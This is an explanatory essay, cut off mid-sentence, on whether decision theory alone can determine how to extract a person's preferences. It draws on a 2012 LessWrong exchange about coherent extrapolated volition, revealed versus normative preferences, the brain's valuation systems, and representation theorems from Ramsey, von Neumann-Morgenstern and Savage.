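# Can the right way of extracting preferences from humans be derived from decision theory alone?

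## The claim and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A textbook problem includes the agent's wants, as a ranking of outcomes or a set of numbers. Real people's wants are not given this way, so anyone who has to choose on a person's behalf, such as a guardian or a government, must first infer what that person wants from their behaviour, their brain or both. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have devised many methods for this, and two methods can give different answers about the same person. This raises the question of what makes one of them correct.

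In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that the right way of extracting preferences from humans can be derived from decision theory alone. The comment stated this in one sentence and gave no derivation. If the proposal is right, a question that seems to belong to psychology or ethics has a technical answer.

### The 2012 exchange

The exchange took place under Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. The post described a theory that three valuation systems in the brain jointly produce human choices, and Muehlhauser wondered whether one of them might hold something like a utility function. He hoped to use that function in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). CEV means acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought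 faster and had grown up further together.

The commenter doubted that the neuroscience could help, because people would on reflection reject most of the outputs of all three systems, and because what a brain computes does not convert easily into considerations about how to decide. Muehlhauser replied that he had only spoken of embracing an *extrapolation* of one system's preferences, which also meant rejecting most of what the systems now produce. He pictured first extracting a person's current preferences and then extrapolating them. The commenter suspected that he was counting on the second step to repair fatal flaws in the first, and called extrapolation in this role "magic that can't work". The commenter argued that an analysis of the brain would instead have to arrive at "the right decision problem" directly, by a formal and automatic procedure. Describing the brain as a handful of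 systems already loses information, and a later correction would have only that simplified description to work on.

Muehlhauser then listed some possibilities, warning that any of them might prove incoherent. One was to extract preferences and then extrapolate them. Another was for a future AI to upload some people (run their minds on a computer), let them reason about their own preferences for a million subjective years, and do something with their conclusions. He also mentioned that game theory and decision theory might yield a single correct response to preferences. He thought Gary Drescher attempted this in the book *Good and Real*.

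The commenter replied that the most promising plan seemed to be one where "the correct way of extracting preferences from humans" needs no further "extrapolation" and "falls out of decision theory".

That sentence presupposes that a correct way of extracting preferences exists, so that two competent analysts with the same facts about a person could not reach conflicting answers and both be right. The extracted preferences are also supposed to need no improvement before anyone acts on them. And the method is supposed to come from decision theory, whereas Muehlhauser had been looking to neuroscience. The commenter presented this as a plan, and one can sensibly pursue a plan before knowing whether it will work. The exchange therefore contains a conjecture and some reasons for dissatisfaction with the alternatives, but no argument that the conjecture is true.

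One reason not to settle for a rough extraction and correct it later came up in the discussion of Muehlhauser's follow-up post of February 2012, *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*. Muehlhauser had expressed interest in algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent behaviour, and one reader dismissed such work as useless. Another reader suggested that an imperfect utility function might do for a start, and was told that "imperfect" here amounts to "arbitrary". A powerful optimiser searches every future it can bring about for the one that best satisfies a wish, but the person who judged the wish to be a good likeness of her preferences considered only the futures she could imagine. If a future that never occurred to her satisfies the wish slightly better than all the rest, she gets that future, however horrible she would find it.

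This argument is strong only when something searches a very wide range of futures. A guardian choosing among a few familiar options can get by with an approximate idea of what her ward wants. Muehlhauser defended the rough methods, arguing that small advances, even along a wrong path, might help people see the right one.

### A decision problem and its parts

The example is a homeowner deciding whether to insure against fire. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 and a co-author, takes it from a textbook by Martin Peterson. Insuring the $100,000 house costs $100, and the house will either burn down or not. The outcomes in the table come from the FAQ, and the utilities are only illustrative.

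| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | No house, $99,900 (utility 900) | House, $100 poorer (utility 999) |
| Do not buy | No house, $0 (utility 0) | House, $0 (utility 1,000) |

A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes by one agent. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the ranking is a pattern in the agent's choices or a state of her mind. This homeowner ranks keeping both the house and the $100 first, the house without the $100 second, the insurance money without the house third, and losing everything last.

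A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An outcome's utility can differ from its monetary value. After a fire, the insured homeowner has lost only $100 on paper, but she rates that outcome 100 units worse than keeping the house at no cost, because the insurance payment does not give her back her home.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by its probability:

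EU(option) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

Suppose she thinks the chance of a fire is 1 in 500. Buying the policy then has an expected utility of 0.002 × 900 + 0.998 × 999, or about 998.8, while not buying it has 0.002 × 0 + 0.998 × 1,000, or 998. So under expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, she should buy it. If she put the chance at 1 in 2,000, buying would have an expected utility of about 998.95 and not buying about 999.5, so she should keep her $100. The probabilities represent her beliefs and the utilities represent her desires. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* interprets them the same way.

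A decision problem is the full specification of a choice: the agent, her options, the possible outcomes, her beliefs about which options lead to which outcomes, and her utility function. Some writers use the term more narrowly, leaving out the probabilities and utilities. The wide sense is more useful here because the commenter wanted to extract a decision problem, which includes more than a utility function.

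Extraction means going from facts about a human to such a decision problem, and above all to its utility function. The LessWrong wiki uses "utility extraction" in a similar sense, for the semi-automatic acquisition of a decision maker's preferences about outcomes. Crazy88 and the co-author point out that nobody can observe a utility function directly, so one has to construct it, for example by asking a person to choose between two options a great many times, with a different pair each time.

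The difficulty shows up as soon as one tries to run the insurance example backwards. An observer knows that the homeowner bought the policy and that fire destroys 1 in 2,000 such houses. On average she has paid $100 to avoid a loss of $50. At least three explanations fit:

- She has the utilities in the table and believes that the risk is 1 in 500.
- She knows the true risk, and an uninsured loss is far worse for her than the table suggests. If its utility is −2,000 instead of 0, buying comes out ahead at 1 in 2,000, by about 998.95 to 998.5.
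- She has the utilities in the table, knows the true risk, and bought the policy by mistake because a salesman hurried her.

Suppose an adviser who knows the true risk must decide whether to renew the policy for her. If an uninsured loss really is that terrible for her, the adviser should renew. If she was misinformed or hurried, the adviser should let the policy lapse. The purchase was the same in every case, so the adviser cannot tell from it whether to renew. Asking her what she thinks the risk is, or watching what she does after reading the fire statistics, would resolve some of the uncertainty. How much such evidence can establish is one of the main disputes about extraction.

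Extrapolation is a further step that changes the extracted preferences into those the person would have after more knowledge, thought or growth. Telling the homeowner the true risk is a borderline case. It may change her ranking of the two options, buying and not buying, without changing her ranking of the four outcomes. Anyone who has extracted her beliefs separately from her utilities can make that correction without changing her utilities. But if she came to care much less about possessions after a year of reflection, her utilities themselves would have changed, and an adviser who acted on the later ones would be relying on an extrapolation. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a series of deliberation levels. A utility function may represent a person's initial intuitions, at level 0, or her impressions after more and more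 deliberation, at levels 1 to N, so someone has to decide which level counts.

### Three theses that are easy to confuse

The strongest form of the commenter's proposal, called the derivation thesis here, is that decision theory determines how to derive a person's decision problem from facts about her, and that the result needs no further changes. If the thesis holds, decision theory and a complete description of the homeowner are enough to determine which explanation of her purchase is true, and the adviser may act on the resulting utilities without changing them.

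A more modest thesis, here called the response thesis, takes the utilities as given and says that decision theory determines what follows from them. Muehlhauser ascribed roughly this view to Drescher, with humans supplying the utilities and theory supplying the single correct response. When the commenter didn't understand the word "response", Muehlhauser tried to explain that by a person's values he meant something like the firing rates of certain groups of neurons, and by normative requirements he meant whatever he would mean by the phrase if he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. The commenter replied that decision theory would then be performing the extrapolation step, after somebody had already carried out the extraction. Muehlhauser said that the view need not presuppose a finished extraction, and that he didn't remember Drescher going into so much detail.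 The commenter concluded that the view would then agree with the plan. Both were relying on memory and on guesses at each other's meaning, so the exchange is poor evidence of what Drescher holds.

The response thesis and the derivation thesis need different support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Such a theory can determine what the homeowner should buy once her utilities and probabilities are given, but that does not show that it can find those utilities and probabilities.

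A well-known kind of result, the representation theorem, goes in the other direction, from preferences to numbers. It proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. This looks like the beginning of an extraction, and is the main reason to take the derivation thesis seriously. But the theorem starts from a set of preferences, and a description of neurons firing or a hand signing a form is not yet a set of preferences.

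The third thesis is the two-step thesis, which Muehlhauser began with: extraction and extrapolation are separate steps with separate justifications. An extraction succeeds if it accurately describes the person's current preferences. An extrapolation also needs an account of which changes count as improvements, since fatigue, flattery or brain injury can also change people's minds. The adviser in the insurance case could know exactly what the homeowner wants today and still not know whether to act on that or on what she would want after a year's thought.

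The commenter raised a difficulty for this picture. If the utility found in the first step only summarizes what the person does, it is unclear why that summary should be a better starting point than the person herself, who contains all the same information and more. If it is instead the utility that ought to guide choice, it is already what one was looking for, and there is nothing to extrapolate. A defender of two steps can answer that the summary is useful because it is simpler than a whole human, or that what ought to guide choice today may differ from what ought to guide it after reflection. Both answers need an argument, and Muehlhauser did not offer one.

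However, whether a procedure has one step or two depends partly on what we call extraction. Write *h* for the facts about a human, *E* for a method of extraction and *X* for a method of extrapolation. The two-step procedure gives *X*(*E*(*h*)). Together, *E* and *X* take us from *h* to a decision problem, so one could call the whole procedure extraction. The commenter made a similar suggestion about CEV. If it builds the preferences that ought to guide choice out of something like an algorithm that specifies behaviour, one could view it as a method of extraction that needs no extrapolation afterwards.

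The condition "no further extrapolation" therefore rules out little on its own, since a procedure that imagines the homeowner wiser, kinder and better read could meet it by calling that step something else. The derivation thesis has content because it requires every part of the procedure, whatever it is called, to come from decision theory. If the procedure includes a rule about which kinds of growth to trust, decision theory has to supply that rule too.

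### What the derivation thesis requires

The natural strict reading of "falls out of decision theory" is that the only inputs are decision theory and the facts about the person. The facts are needed because nobody could derive the homeowner's fear of fire from axioms. This reading excludes any separate normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what someone wants, or about what counts as a mistake, that no observation of behaviour can establish. A looser reading would allow a few such assumptions as long as decision theory determined most of the answer. The looser claim is easier to defend, but it lacks the promise that made the proposal interesting, since people who disagreed about the extra assumptions could extract different preferences from the same person.

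On the strict reading, decision theory must settle each of these questions, or show that it does not matter:

- Which meaning of utility is at stake? A number that predicts whether the homeowner will renew her policy may not be a number that anyone should act on for her sake.
- Which data go in? Candidates include her actual choices, the choices she would make in situations that never arise, what she says about herself, and the state of her brain. The purchase alone left three explanations standing, and a theory that tells an agent how to use her own beliefs and desires does not obviously tell an outsider where to look for them.
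- Which decision theory does the extracting? crazy88 and the co-author describe cases in which many people, even after careful thought, choose against expected utility theory, while some theorists hold that the people are wrong and the theory right. Two theories that disagree about what is rational can attribute different utilities to the same choice.
- Which events count as decisions? Signing the form looks like one. Letting the policy lapse because the reminder went to an old address looks like something else, though the homeowner ends up uninsured just as surely as if she had weighed the matter and declined. A method that treats the lapse as a choice will find in it a preference for going without cover.
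- What counts as a mistake? The hurried homeowner acted against her own utilities, and an observer can say so only with some independent grip on what those utilities are. One can treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a "true" utility function, as the algorithms that interested Muehlhauser do, but a bias that always pushes the same way is not random. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either.
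- Is anything left to extrapolate? Even an extraction with no errors in it would describe the homeowner as she is now, and she may herself want her adviser to give some weight to the person she hopes to become. If she does, that wish is one of her present preferences, and a good enough extraction should already include it. If she has no such wish, a defender of extrapolation has to explain why anyone should override what she wants in favour of what she would want.

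## Descriptive and normative meanings of utility

Whether decision theory can extract a utility function from a person depends partly on what the function's numbers stand for. Writers use "utility" for at least three things: a numerical summary of someone's choices, a quantity in her mind or brain that causes them, and a standard that ought to guide them. The first two are descriptive, since they concern what she in fact chooses, and the third is normative.

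An example in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, which Muehlhauser took from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, shows how these meanings can differ. An animal learns to press a lever for cheese. Someone then poisons the cheese, but the animal keeps pressing out of habit. A summary of its behaviour must give pressing a higher number than not pressing. The animal's brain gives pressing a high value too, stored while the cheese was good, and this value causes the pressing. But anyone choosing on the animal's behalf should rank pressing below not pressing.

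### Summaries of choice

Many economists interpret preference in terms of behaviour. On this reading, "she prefers tea to coffee" means only that she chooses tea, or would choose it, when she can have either. A utility function represents such choices with numbers and does not describe her mind.

Without some restriction on the utility function, any behaviour can be described as maximising utility. One reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed giving utility 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and less to everything else, so that everybody maximises utility all the time. Another reader, who had often seen the idea, called it the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

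Another example from the thread is a mind that, offered two options at a time, takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utilities for A, B and C fit these choices, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Utilities can fit if they are assigned to each outcome together with the menu it came from: 1 for "A, when B was available", 0 for "B, when A was available", and so on. But as the participant who gave the example pointed out, this writes the mind's errors into its utilities. A swindler could charge the mind a small fee for each swap, from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, until it had no money left, and the function would assign a higher utility to making each swap than to refusing it.

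Economists avoid the problem by fixing how they describe the options and requiring consistent choices among them, so the claim that someone has a utility function could be false. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading partly because it applies widely. It covers choices that people make on impulse, out of habit, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons, provided that the choices are consistent.

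### States of mind

On the mentalist reading, preferences are real states of mind that cause behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare them to electrons, which physicists accept without observing them directly. They mainly argue against the "mindless economics" of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that people's choices are both the only evidence for an economic theory and its entire subject matter. Dietrich and List reply that a theory's subject matter can differ from its evidence, as when an archaeologist whose only evidence is broken pots theorises about the people who used them.

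Dietrich and List's positive argument is that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real because the best theories of economic decision-making posit things that play those roles. Scientists normally treat what their best theories posit as real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The argument is only as persuasive as the theories are good, and someone impressed by how often people violate the axioms may not think the theories are good enough. Dietrich and List also confine the argument to economics as a descriptive science. If it succeeds, it shows that people have preferences, but leaves open whether anyone should act on them.

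An example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Dietrich and List discuss, shows why mental states matter when extracting preferences. A dinner guest who can have a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small one are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may be politely leaving the biggest apple for somebody else, but there are other possible explanations. For example, he may be dieting, and may have taken the medium apple the first time because taking the smallest of three would have drawn comment. If the host wants to leave an apple in the guest's bedroom, where manners don't matter, it should be the large one if the guest was being polite and the small one if he is dieting. The host can't tell which is true from the guest's choices at the table, but might find out by asking him.

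Thoma accepts that such explanations are worth having but denies that a utility function contains them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but that on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. To fit one consistent ranking to both mornings, he would have to describe the outcomes in far more detail, such as tea of this quality, with this much caffeine, on the day of a meeting, with enough left in the packet. Thoma doubts that people generally have attitudes to anything so specific. Her liking for the taste of coffee and her wish to stay calm explain her choices, and a ranking of the detailed outcomes leaves out how those simpler attitudes combined to produce them. She recommends treating the ranking as a summary of choices, from which one may then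 infer the simpler attitudes.

Some philosophers reject this division. Guala, in *Preferences*, argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, rather than behavioural regularities or mental states, and that different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that Dietrich and List's position, which identifies mental states by the role they play, reduces to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, their version of mentalism is closer to the behavioural reading than it looks.

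### From describing to advising

Extracting preferences begins with describing a person and ends with advice about how to act for her. One reading of utility may not serve both purposes. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for description, but that normative uses of the theory require the behaviourist one.

One argument for Okasha's view is that the usual case for maximising expected utility defends rules about preferences, and utilities are just the numbers that represent preferences obeying those rules. If utility is instead a psychological quantity that exists beforehand, such as strength of desire, we need a further argument that a person should maximise its average. She might reasonably accept a lower average in return for protection against the worst outcomes. An extracted utility function would then change its meaning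 between describing her and advising her, and even if it described her accurately, it would not follow that she should maximise it.

The behavioural reading also has trouble with advice. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* sets out the argument that utility has too little normative force if it only measures preference and choice always reveals preference. A person can use such a theory to make her preferences consistent, but it cannot restrict what she chooses in a new situation. Suppose someone offers the homeowner flood insurance for the first time. If her preference just is what she chooses, she will have chosen what she prefers whether she buys it or not. A behaviourist may say that the preference already exists, as a fact about what she would choose. That fact would let her adviser predict her decision, but it would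 not help her make it.

Economists meet the same gap in practice. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining the company, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan where they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% where the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Taken as revealed preferences, these choices would mean that most employees prefer not to join under one default and prefer to join under the other, but it is hard to believe that the default changed what they wanted for retirement.

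Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that the two kinds of preference may differ: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs across time. They also review six ways of inferring normative preferences, including giving more weight to experienced choosers and asking people what they want, but call none of them ideal. They think governments should advise people only where the measures tend to agree, and should withdraw where the measures conflict. This approach does not give a unique answer that any competent analyst would reach.

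### The dilemma about extrapolation

The commenter who proposed the derivation thesis also raised a brief and tentative objection to the two-step thesis. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- An extracted utility function is either merely descriptive or already normative.
- A merely descriptive function is no more useful, for finding out how to act, than the human it describes.
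- A normative function cannot be extrapolated any further.
- So a separate extrapolation step has no proper input.

A summary of a person can be useful even though everything in it came from her, because it separates things that she presents mixed together. The claim about usefulness is right that any recommendation we can compute from the summary we could also compute from her, by making the summary along the way. But the same reasoning would show that a doctor gains nothing from a blood test, since the patient already contains all the information in the results.

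One of the six methods that Beshears and colleagues review works in just this way. In structural estimation, an economist first fits a descriptive model of behaviour, errors included, with a set of parameters θ. She then applies normative axioms that turn θ into normative preferences. Take someone who can make an investment that costs her 4 units of utility when she makes it and brings her 6 units one period later. She gives full weight to what happens now and half weight (β = ½) to everything later. Looking ahead, she finds the investment attractive:

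−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

When the moment comes, the cost gets full weight and she backs out:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

Her plans and her actions reveal opposite preferences, but a single descriptive model with β = ½ fits both. An economist who holds that delay as such should not count can set β to 1. The investment is then worth −4 + 6 = 2, so she should make it. The descriptive function was worth correcting as an intermediate result, and because the model had isolated β, it was easier to correct than the whole person.

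This reply works only if the model has isolated something real. Beshears and colleagues observe that a household's low savings may reflect a high discount rate and an accurate forecast of future health costs, or a low discount rate and a forecast that is too low. Both descriptions fit the same savings, but the first calls for addressing the household's impatience, if anything, and the second for correcting its forecast. If utility is only bookkeeping, the two descriptions are equally good and the commenter's premise stands. A defender of the two steps therefore has to describe what causes the choices. If Thoma is right that a utility function omits the simpler attitudes behind a choice, the defender needs a model of how the person decides, with the utility function as only one part.

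The commenter's worry about lost information also applies to such models, and Beshears and colleagues admit that structural estimates may be unreliable if the model is misspecified.

The correction also needs a source for its axiom. Under many versions of decision theory, the investor's reversal is irrational. But a person who discounts the future at a steady rate never reverses her plans, and Beshears and colleagues say it is still not obvious that her rate should have normative status. They put the rate that households reveal at around 5% a year. The *Stern report* of 2006, on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% on ethical grounds. Consistency gives no reason to prefer either figure. So the economists' method answers the dilemma, but a supporter of the derivation thesis cannot adopt it without showing that decision theory provides the axioms.

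An extracted function can be descriptive as a whole and still contain a normative part. In another of the economists' examples, the analyst estimates a person's attitude to risk and her discounting together, but gives normative status only to her attitude to risk. The commenter could answer that sorting the parts is the entire problem, and that the sorted function is normative and needs nothing more. That seems fair, but the disagreement then becomes one about method, over whether to describe the person first and sort afterwards, as the economists do, or to find a procedure that doesn't require describing her.

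The remaining premise is that a normative function cannot be extrapolated further. This is true by definition if "normative" means "what should guide choice once every consideration is in". But people also use the word for what should guide choice on present understanding, which can change. A doctor may be right to prescribe one drug on today's results and another on tomorrow's. The commenter could reply that a complete normative function already ranks "decide now" against "learn more and decide later", so seeking further reflection is one of the actions it recommends. A defender of extrapolation would then have to find a change that improves the function but that the function itself does not recommend. Correcting a bad measurement of someone's normative preferences would not count, because it changes only the analyst's estimate of the function.

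### The three valuation systems

Muehlhauser hoped that one of the brain's three valuation systems might make the sorting easier. The model-based system learns what leads to what and picks an action by working through the possible consequences. The model-free system stores how well actions have turned out and repeats those that did well. The Pavlovian system has built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from what is unpleasant. These responses can persist even when an experimenter has arranged for approaching the food to move it away and retreating to bring it closer. The other two systems exist alongside the model-based one because planning everything would take too much computation.

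Suppose that, in the lever case, good cheese is worth 10 to the animal, poisoned cheese −50, and doing nothing 0. While the cheese is good, the model-based and model-free systems both value pressing at 10. After the poisoning, a model-based system that knows about the poison recomputes the value of pressing as −50 and stops. The model-free system does not represent the cheese. It has only the stored value of 10 for pressing, which is higher than the 0 for doing nothing, so it keeps pressing.

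According to the chapter Muehlhauser quotes, an animal's decision systems can produce quite different choices even if they share a single utility function for outcomes. In the lever case, nothing in the animal favours eating poison. The stored value of pressing the lever is out of date, and one can call the pressing a mistake without preferring one system's goals to another's. One of the post's readers noted that a utility function is different from an algorithm for maximising it, so three algorithms may serve one function. The example is therefore good evidence that habits can fail to serve what an animal wants, but it gives no reason to think that the model-based system alone has the animal's real values and the model-free system has the wrong ones.

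Muehlhauser favoured the model-based system because, on reflection, he might embrace an extrapolation of its preferences while rejecting the outputs of the other two as products of "dumb systems that evolved for their computational simplicity". (He first wrote that he *would* embrace it.) But if reflection consists largely of modelling the world and working through consequences, he would be using the model-based system to evaluate itself. The appeal to reflection also relies on extrapolation, and we do not yet have a reason from decision theory to trust extrapolation.

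Mentalism doesn't help him choose either. Dietrich and List identify a state as a preference by its role in motivating the agent's actions, and the stored value of the lever plays that role while habit is in control. They also deny that explanations in terms of brain processes can replace explanations in terms of mental states, so they would not expect to find a person's preferences by picking out a part of her brain.

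Yudkowsky distrusted the proposal because it was so convenient. Keeping only the part with a coherent utility function would make CEV far easier, but he expected someone to then announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One reader offered a possible example from introspection, which the reader called weak evidence. The reader's resistance to killing a million people to save a million and ten did not seem to come from the part of the mind that does the arithmetic. It felt more like avoiding something unpleasant, which is Pavlovian. Another reader suspected that people get much of their fun from instinctive actions, so a world built to suit their plans might not be much fun to live in.

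The worry also has an evolutionary version. Natural selection acted on the combined output of the systems, so it could not make any one of them safe to use alone. One reader suggested that the model-based system might value an outcome at 5 when everyone would agree that it is worth more than 20, because another system always supplied the other 15 or so. If the best alternative is worth 12, the systems together choose correctly, but the model-based system alone would choose the alternative. A second reader thought that only one system might be active at a time, in which case their values would not be added together, but said that nobody yet knew what determines which system takes over. A much later commenter went further than Yudkowsky, claiming that the innate responses are the only original source of value and that the planning system merely learns to predict them. If that is right, discarding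 the Pavlovian system would remove the source of the values that Muehlhauser wanted to keep.

Some commenters in the thread doubted the three-system model. One who had seen part of Dayan's chapter thought it inferred the systems mainly from psychology and behaviour, and Muehlhauser replied that the full text had some evidence from the brain. Others suspected that there was only one system, which behaved inconsistently, or that the systems were too entangled to separate. Muehlhauser also said that nobody knew how the three inputs produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

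Better neuroscience could settle those points without settling whose values count. Everyone violates the axioms of decision theory to some extent, so any utility function for a human describes an idealised version of that person. Defenders of the mentalist reading accept this. *Reply to Hausman* (2023), for example, credits the philosopher Daniel Hausman with conceding that the theory's constraints are idealisations. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the properties of a descriptive idealisation don't easily carry over to a normative one. A descriptive idealisation may drop whatever makes little difference to its predictions. Suppose a model predicts the homeowner's spending almost perfectly but treats the one cheque she sends her brother each year as noise. That simplification is sensible for predicting her spending, but if her adviser manages her finances by following the model,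 her brother will stop getting the cheque.

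## What choices reveal about someone who obeys the axioms

Real people break the axioms of decision theory, so it is easy to doubt that the theory could extract their beliefs and utilities. The derivation thesis has its best chance with someone who obeys the axioms, so suppose that the homeowner's preferences are perfectly consistent and that an observer knows how she would choose between any two options.

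### Measuring utility with gambles

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only how she ranks them. A ranking is not enough for calculating expected utilities, because two sets of utilities that give the same ranking can differ on which gamble is best.

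Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than choices between certain outcomes, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their method and the five axioms behind it. In the axioms, the options A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries with known odds.

- Completeness: given any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
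- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she ranks some lottery between A and C above B, and some other lottery between them below B.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a lottery that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, at least as much as a lottery that yields B with that probability, and otherwise C.
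- Reduction: she is indifferent between two lotteries that yield the same prizes with the same overall odds, even if one of them has more stages.

To measure a utility, take someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then offer her a choice between B for sure and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes B. Suppose that she is indifferent when *p* is 70%. If she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, then

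u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The numbers in the insurance example now have a definite meaning. On a scale from 0 for losing everything to 1,000 for losing nothing, the homeowner gave 900 to having the insurance money without the house. This means she would be indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing everything. The method also works for outcomes beyond the ends of the scale. On a scale where u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, if she likes D better than A and is indifferent between A for sure and an even chance of D or C, then 1 = 0.5 × u(D), so u(D) = 2.

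The observer chose the numbers 1 and 0 arbitrarily. He could have used any other scale of the form u′ = *a*u + *b*, with *a* greater than 0. Every option's expected utility would change from EU to *a*EU + *b*, which keeps the options in the same order. Temperature scales are similar. 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A rise from 10°C to 20°C still equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. In the same way, the step from C to B is 7/3 as large as the step from B to A, whichever scale the observer uses.

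The method assumes that she maximises expected utility in order to find her utilities, which may look circular. The textbook's reply is that anyone who measures something unobservable has to assume how it relates to something observable. The method can also fail. If someone prefers A to B but would not give up B for a chance of A that carried any risk of C, no lottery between A and C matches B, so the observer cannot give B a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method yields a utility function representing a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the five axioms, and that the function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

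This comes close to what the derivation thesis describes. The observer used decision theory to choose his questions and the homeowner's choices to answer them, without being told what she ought to want. A second competent observer would arrive at the same function, up to a change of scale.

### Recovering beliefs as well

Von Neumann's method uses lotteries with known odds, but nobody tells the homeowner the odds of a fire. Ramsey showed how to find her beliefs and her utilities together.

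He starts by looking for an event N that she does not care about and considers exactly 50% likely, such as the number of stars being even. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B. The observer offers her two gambles, "A if N, otherwise B" and "B if N, otherwise A". If she is indifferent between them, then

P(N)u(A) + (1 − P(N))u(B) = P(N)u(B) + (1 − P(N))u(A)

and P(N) must be ½. The observer can now use N as a coin. Any prize that she likes exactly as much as a gamble on N between A and B has a utility halfway between theirs. He can then halve the intervals again, and so on, until he has the utilities of all the prizes. To find how likely she thinks some other event X is, he looks for a prize A that she likes exactly as much as the gamble "B if X, otherwise C". Then

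P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

For the homeowner, going without insurance is a gamble that yields 0 if there is a fire and 1,000 if there is not. Suppose that she likes it exactly as much as a sure prize worth 998. Then her probability for a fire is (998 − 1,000) / (0 − 1,000), or 1 in 500. If the equivalent prize were worth 999.5, her probability would be 1 in 2,000. Her purchase alone could not tell the observer whether she overestimated the risk or dreaded the loss, but Ramsey's method apparently can. (It would expose a purchase made by mistake only if the mistake made her choices inconsistent.)

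Ramsey needed eight axioms, and not all of them look like requirements of rationality. For example, a person can be rational without having an event like N. Leonard Savage's better-known theorem of 1954 has a similar problem. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains that Savage treats an act as a list of its outcomes in each possible state of the world, and assumes that every such list describes an act the person can rank. These lists include "constant acts", which have the same outcome in every state. The homeowner, for example, would have to rank an act that leaves her house standing even in the state where it burns down.

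Elliott thinks this assumption is less damaging than critics suppose. If a person cares about only two or three things, Savage needs only a few broad outcomes, and for each one there may well be an act that guarantees it. Other theorists have since proved similar theorems from weaker assumptions. But using constant acts also means assuming that an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state, and that assumption is harder to do without.

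### Same choices, different beliefs

A trader is betting on the exchange rate between dollars and a currency called crowns. Tomorrow a crown will be worth either $4 or $1. She ranks her bets by 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is her payoff in dollars if a crown is worth $4 and x₂ is her payoff in dollars if it is worth $1.

One observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at either exchange rate, and concludes that she considers the two rates equally likely. Another observer assumes that a crown is worth the same to her at either rate. Since $x buys x/4 crowns at one rate and x crowns at the other, he gives each crown a utility of 2.5 and arrives at different numbers:

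| | If a crown is worth $4 | If a crown is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dollars: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant dollars: utility of $x | x | x |
| Constant crowns: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Constant crowns: utility of $x | 0.625x | 2.5x |

Both 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 equal 0.5, so the observers always predict the same choice. For example, they agree that she would rather have $10 if a crown is worth $4 than $8 if it is worth $1, because the expected utilities are 5 and 4. But they disagree about what she expects to happen tomorrow. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discuss an example with two currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities*.

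The trick works for any number of states. Let p be the probability of state s, and let uₛ(x) be the utility of outcome x in that state. Replace the probabilities with any others, qₛ, that are zero in the same states, and replace the utilities with

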